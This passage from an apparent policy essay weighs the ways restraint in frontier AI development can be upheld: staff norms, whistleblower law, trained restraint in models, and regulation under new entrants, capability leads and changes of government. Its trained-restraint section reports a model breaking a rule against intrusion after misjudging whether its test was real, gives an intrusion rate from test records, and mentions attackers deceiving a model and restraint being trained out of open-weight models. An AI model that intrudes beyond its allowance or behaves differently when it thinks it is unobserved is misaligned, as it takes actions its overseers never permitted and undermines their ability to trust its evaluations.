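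During an argument about pacing in November, some Anthropic staff asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if OpenAI carried on, according to a New York Times article that Hashim and colleagues quote. Amodei rejected the idea and urged them to stop listening to outside activists. The company clearly did not yet take restraint for granted, though such an argument could still affect what managers think they can ask of staff. Mrinank Sharma, who once led a safeguards team at Anthropic, told former colleagues that constant overwork kept them from thinking clearly. Constant rushing may also keep people from asking whether they should meet a deadline.

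The law can make it safer for staff to object. SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. California also protects workers in general who report a breach of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. California's November report would extend the protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. These protections do little for staff when a company's conduct is reckless but legal and the danger is not yet specific enough to prove.

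### Restraint trained into the model

Developers can also try to make a model follow a norm. The constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe how a model should behave, including what it should refuse to do. In one common training method, the model writes several answers, and a person or another model grades them against such a document. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those with high grades more likely.

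A developer can give every copy of a model the same instruction at once, and can remove it just as quickly. No government can do this with its soldiers. It can issue a manual and punish disobedience, but recruits arrive with consciences they formed elsewhere, and changing an army's habits takes years. A president who wanted to abandon a norm that thousands of officers believed in would have to persuade or replace them, whereas a developer needs only to retrain its model. In that respect, trained restraint is more like a company's promise than like internalisation in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

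Training shapes what a model tends to do, but the document does not control the model while it is running. Claude Mythos 5 had apparently learned the rule against intrusion, but broke it after misjudging whether its test was real. The attackers of 2025 exploited a similar weakness by deceiving Claude about their work. Reinforcement learning can also weaken the document's influence, because it rewards a model for finishing its task.

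Even rare failures matter when a model runs often. Anthropic found about one intrusion per 23,500 runs in its old test records. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43. The model probably had no opportunity to reach an outsider in most of those runs, so the rate is probably higher when it does have one.

A model has no money or career to lose, so any penalty for its conduct has to fall on the people who built or used it. Training models to show restraint can support a norm against unauthorized hacking by models, but it does little to support a norm about how fast developers build more powerful ones, because a model that would never break into a computer doesn't stop its developer from training a more powerful successor. Trained restraint is weaker still in open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model can train the restraint away.

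### New entrants, sudden leads and changes of government

| Mechanism | A new entrant | A sudden capability lead | A change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | EU rules apply if it sells in Europe; California's framework duty waits for revenue | Fines are small beside the prize, above all in California | Legislators can repeal it, or officials can stop enforcing it |
| Proposed waiting periods and shutdown orders | Work only where officials have authority | Could stop the leader, if officials know about the model | Need officials willing to use them |
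| Agreement between competitors | Does not bind a company that never signed | The leader gains most by leaving | New officials may withdraw permission |
| Customers, insurers and lenders | It has few customers to lose | Customers and investors may prefer the leader | Little effect, apart from public purchasing |
| Civil liability | It may be unable to pay | Damages come after the harm | Courts change more slowly than governments |
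| Staff norms | It can hire people who do not share them | Only a few insiders may know | Staff can keep them, but may face pressure |
| Trained restraint | It trains its own model | The developer can retrain the model | A government may demand a version without it |

A wealthy start-up could avoid several of these mechanisms. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework depends on the previous year's revenue, so a company funded by investors could train a frontier model before the requirement applied. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have applied its strictest checks only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI. Those thresholds spare small companies the expense of complying, but neither revenue nor spending measures how dangerous a model is.

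Extending the checks to everyone would also create a problem for new developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that if the government licenses only a few assessors, a new developer could run out of money while waiting for one. A fairer rule would base the threshold for checks on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, and have the government pay for a small developer's first assessment.

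Changes of government have already weakened AI law in some places and strengthened it in others. In May Colorado repealed its broad AI law of 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. Trump's administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that in February the administration also tried to stop a Utah bill modelled largely on SB 53, even though the bill's sponsor was a Republican. The November elections then brought Democrats six more governorships. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would protect restraint better than federal or state law alone, because state laws would be hard for a hostile president to undo and the federal minimum would still apply in states with hostile governors.

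A sudden lead is the hardest threat to counter. If a secret training run promised a developer an advantage worth $100 billion, California would have to prove 100,000 violations to fine it that much. Only an order to stop could reliably outweigh that gain, and officials would have to know about the model before the developer had used it to get further ahead. California's November report would help, since it would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Officials who saw a sharp rise in that number could act before a developer gained such a lead.
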